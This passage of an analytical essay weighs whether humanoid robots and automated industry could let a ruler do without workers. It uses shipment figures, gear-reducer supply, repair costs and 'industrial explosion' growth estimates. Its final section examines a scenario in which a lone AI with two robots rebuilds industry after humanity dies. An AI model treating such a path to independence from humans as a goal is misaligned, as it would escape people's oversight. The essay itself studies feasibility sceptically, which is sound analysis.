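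Lee told Cotra that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number has risen rapidly, but few of the robots do the kind of work he meant. In the first half of 2026, more than 60 percent went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, according to *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026). Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. Shops, theme parks and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

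Denain and Rivière consider the growth rate of humanoids unreliable because people who buy a robot for research or publicity may not buy a thousand more. Sales to industry will be a better test of demand. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecasts that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will take 72 percent of new humanoids in 2027. Buyers have been more cautious so far. The warehouse company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids over four years, but only if trials that begin in 2027 succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

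### Gears, factories and repair bills

Even if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, building enough of them would take time. Denain and Rivière found that the scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a simple humanoid needs six, so current output could supply at most 500,000 robots a year, and only if no other industry bought any. If humanoid production doubled every year, it would reach that limit around 2030. More dexterous hands could at least triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

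Suppliers are already expanding, and Denain and Rivière expect enough reducers for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think 5 to 10 million a year would be plausible by the end of 2030. They assume people run the expansion. AI engineers might find designs that need fewer gears, but they would still have to wait for gear-cutting machines.

Factories are a smaller obstacle. Building a new one takes 6 to 9 months in China if spending is unlimited and two years or more in most Western countries, but an American car plant can switch products in 6 to 10 months. Tesla is converting a former car plant in Fremont, California, to make humanoids, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Governments can also speed up production by taking control of industry. In the Second World War, the annual growth of American fighter plane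 production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold.

Denain and Rivière estimate that expanding production to 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 40,000 workers to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Most of these jobs don't require advanced skills, so a ruler could fill them more easily than chip engineering jobs.

Lee's objections about durability and repair cost are harder to answer with production figures. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. The calculation leaves out repairs and assumes the robot works as fast as a person. At half that speed, its work is worth $15 an hour. The robot would then take 250 days to pay for itself if repairs cost $10 per hour of work, and would never pay for itself if they cost $15.

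Robots simpler than humanoids can last for years. Brooks reports that a robot from his former company Rethink Robotics, with an arm but no legs, ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory, the equivalent of about four years nonstop. This fits Lee's view that specialized machines will outlast humanoids, but it also means a state could automate many fixed jobs before humanoids become durable.

Brooks also doubts that robots will keep getting cheaper the way computer chips did. In Robust AI's *The Myth Buster*, he says that lifting things takes energy and that engineers could at best make robots about twice as efficient. However, competition can cut prices without making robots more efficient. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese companies sell four-legged robots for over 90 percent less than the American company Boston Dynamics charges.

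### An industrial explosion

Robots could also build more robots. Forethought calls the rapid growth that might follow an "industrial explosion". In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without people, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. A ruler would stop needing manual workers in the second phase. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to advanced AI but win the industrial race. China would have a head start, since its companies shipped more than 97 percent of the humanoid robots that TechNode's source counted in the first half of 2026.

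Binder estimated the speed of such growth from American input-output tables covering 402 industries. Today's economy can't expand much faster because there would be no one to staff new factories. If machines could do all the work, most output could go into building more machines, and production would double roughly every year, or in less than two years with construction delays. He expects a slower start, with electricity generation taking about four years to double for the first time. He also expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years.

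Binder's estimate has no starting date, because it begins when AI can do the cognitive work that people do. It also depends on how long machines last:

yearly growth = new machines built per machine − share of machines that wear out

If each machine can help build one new machine a year and lasts ten years on average, the stock grows by 90 percent a year. If machines last two years, it grows by 50 percent. If they last only one year, they only replace themselves, so durability can determine whether there is an explosion at all.

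Binder argues that workers freed from other jobs could do the tasks that resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good defense of rapid growth, but a ruler would still depend on workers. An economy 20 times as large that used its entire workforce for the last task could still be vulnerable to a general strike. Binder also expects the early boom to draw more people into factories, which would strengthen workers' position just before they lost it. He warns that once automation is complete, every state could become like an oil state that can ignore its people.

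### Rebuilding from salvaged parts

A more extreme argument is that AI would not need an industrial economy to start with. In this scenario, everyone has died and one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann remains, running on a single chip with a solar panel and controlling two robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, they can start another copy of the AI, and they can build more robots from scrap to share the work. Eventually they could restart mines and factories.

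Critics reply that power plants would fail within weeks or months, long before the machines could make new chips. The solar panel is meant to avoid that problem. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but a good electrician could rewire one with car batteries, so a very capable AI with working robots probably could too. With its own power supply, the AI would have years to rebuild.

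Today's hardware would need a much larger power supply. A server with eight GPUs draws about 10 kilowatts, while a 400-watt solar panel produces perhaps 80 watts averaged over day and night. One server would therefore need about 125 panels, plus batteries. The argument depends on a highly capable AI fitting on far less hardware than the leading models use now.

The two robots are a greater weakness. If each breaks down once a week on average and the other can fix it in a day, both will be broken at once after about five weeks on average, with nobody left to repair them. If each runs for a year on average between breakdowns, that time rises to about 184 years. These figures assume that either robot can repair any fault in the other and always has the right part.

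Growth from two robots to 17 million would also be slow, since it takes 23 doublings, or more than eleven years at one every six months. Chips in constant use would wear out before then, so the AI would need a store of unused ones or a working chip factory. A government would begin with thousands of robots, working power plants and people who could help, so it could survive many early failures that would end the two-robot experiment.
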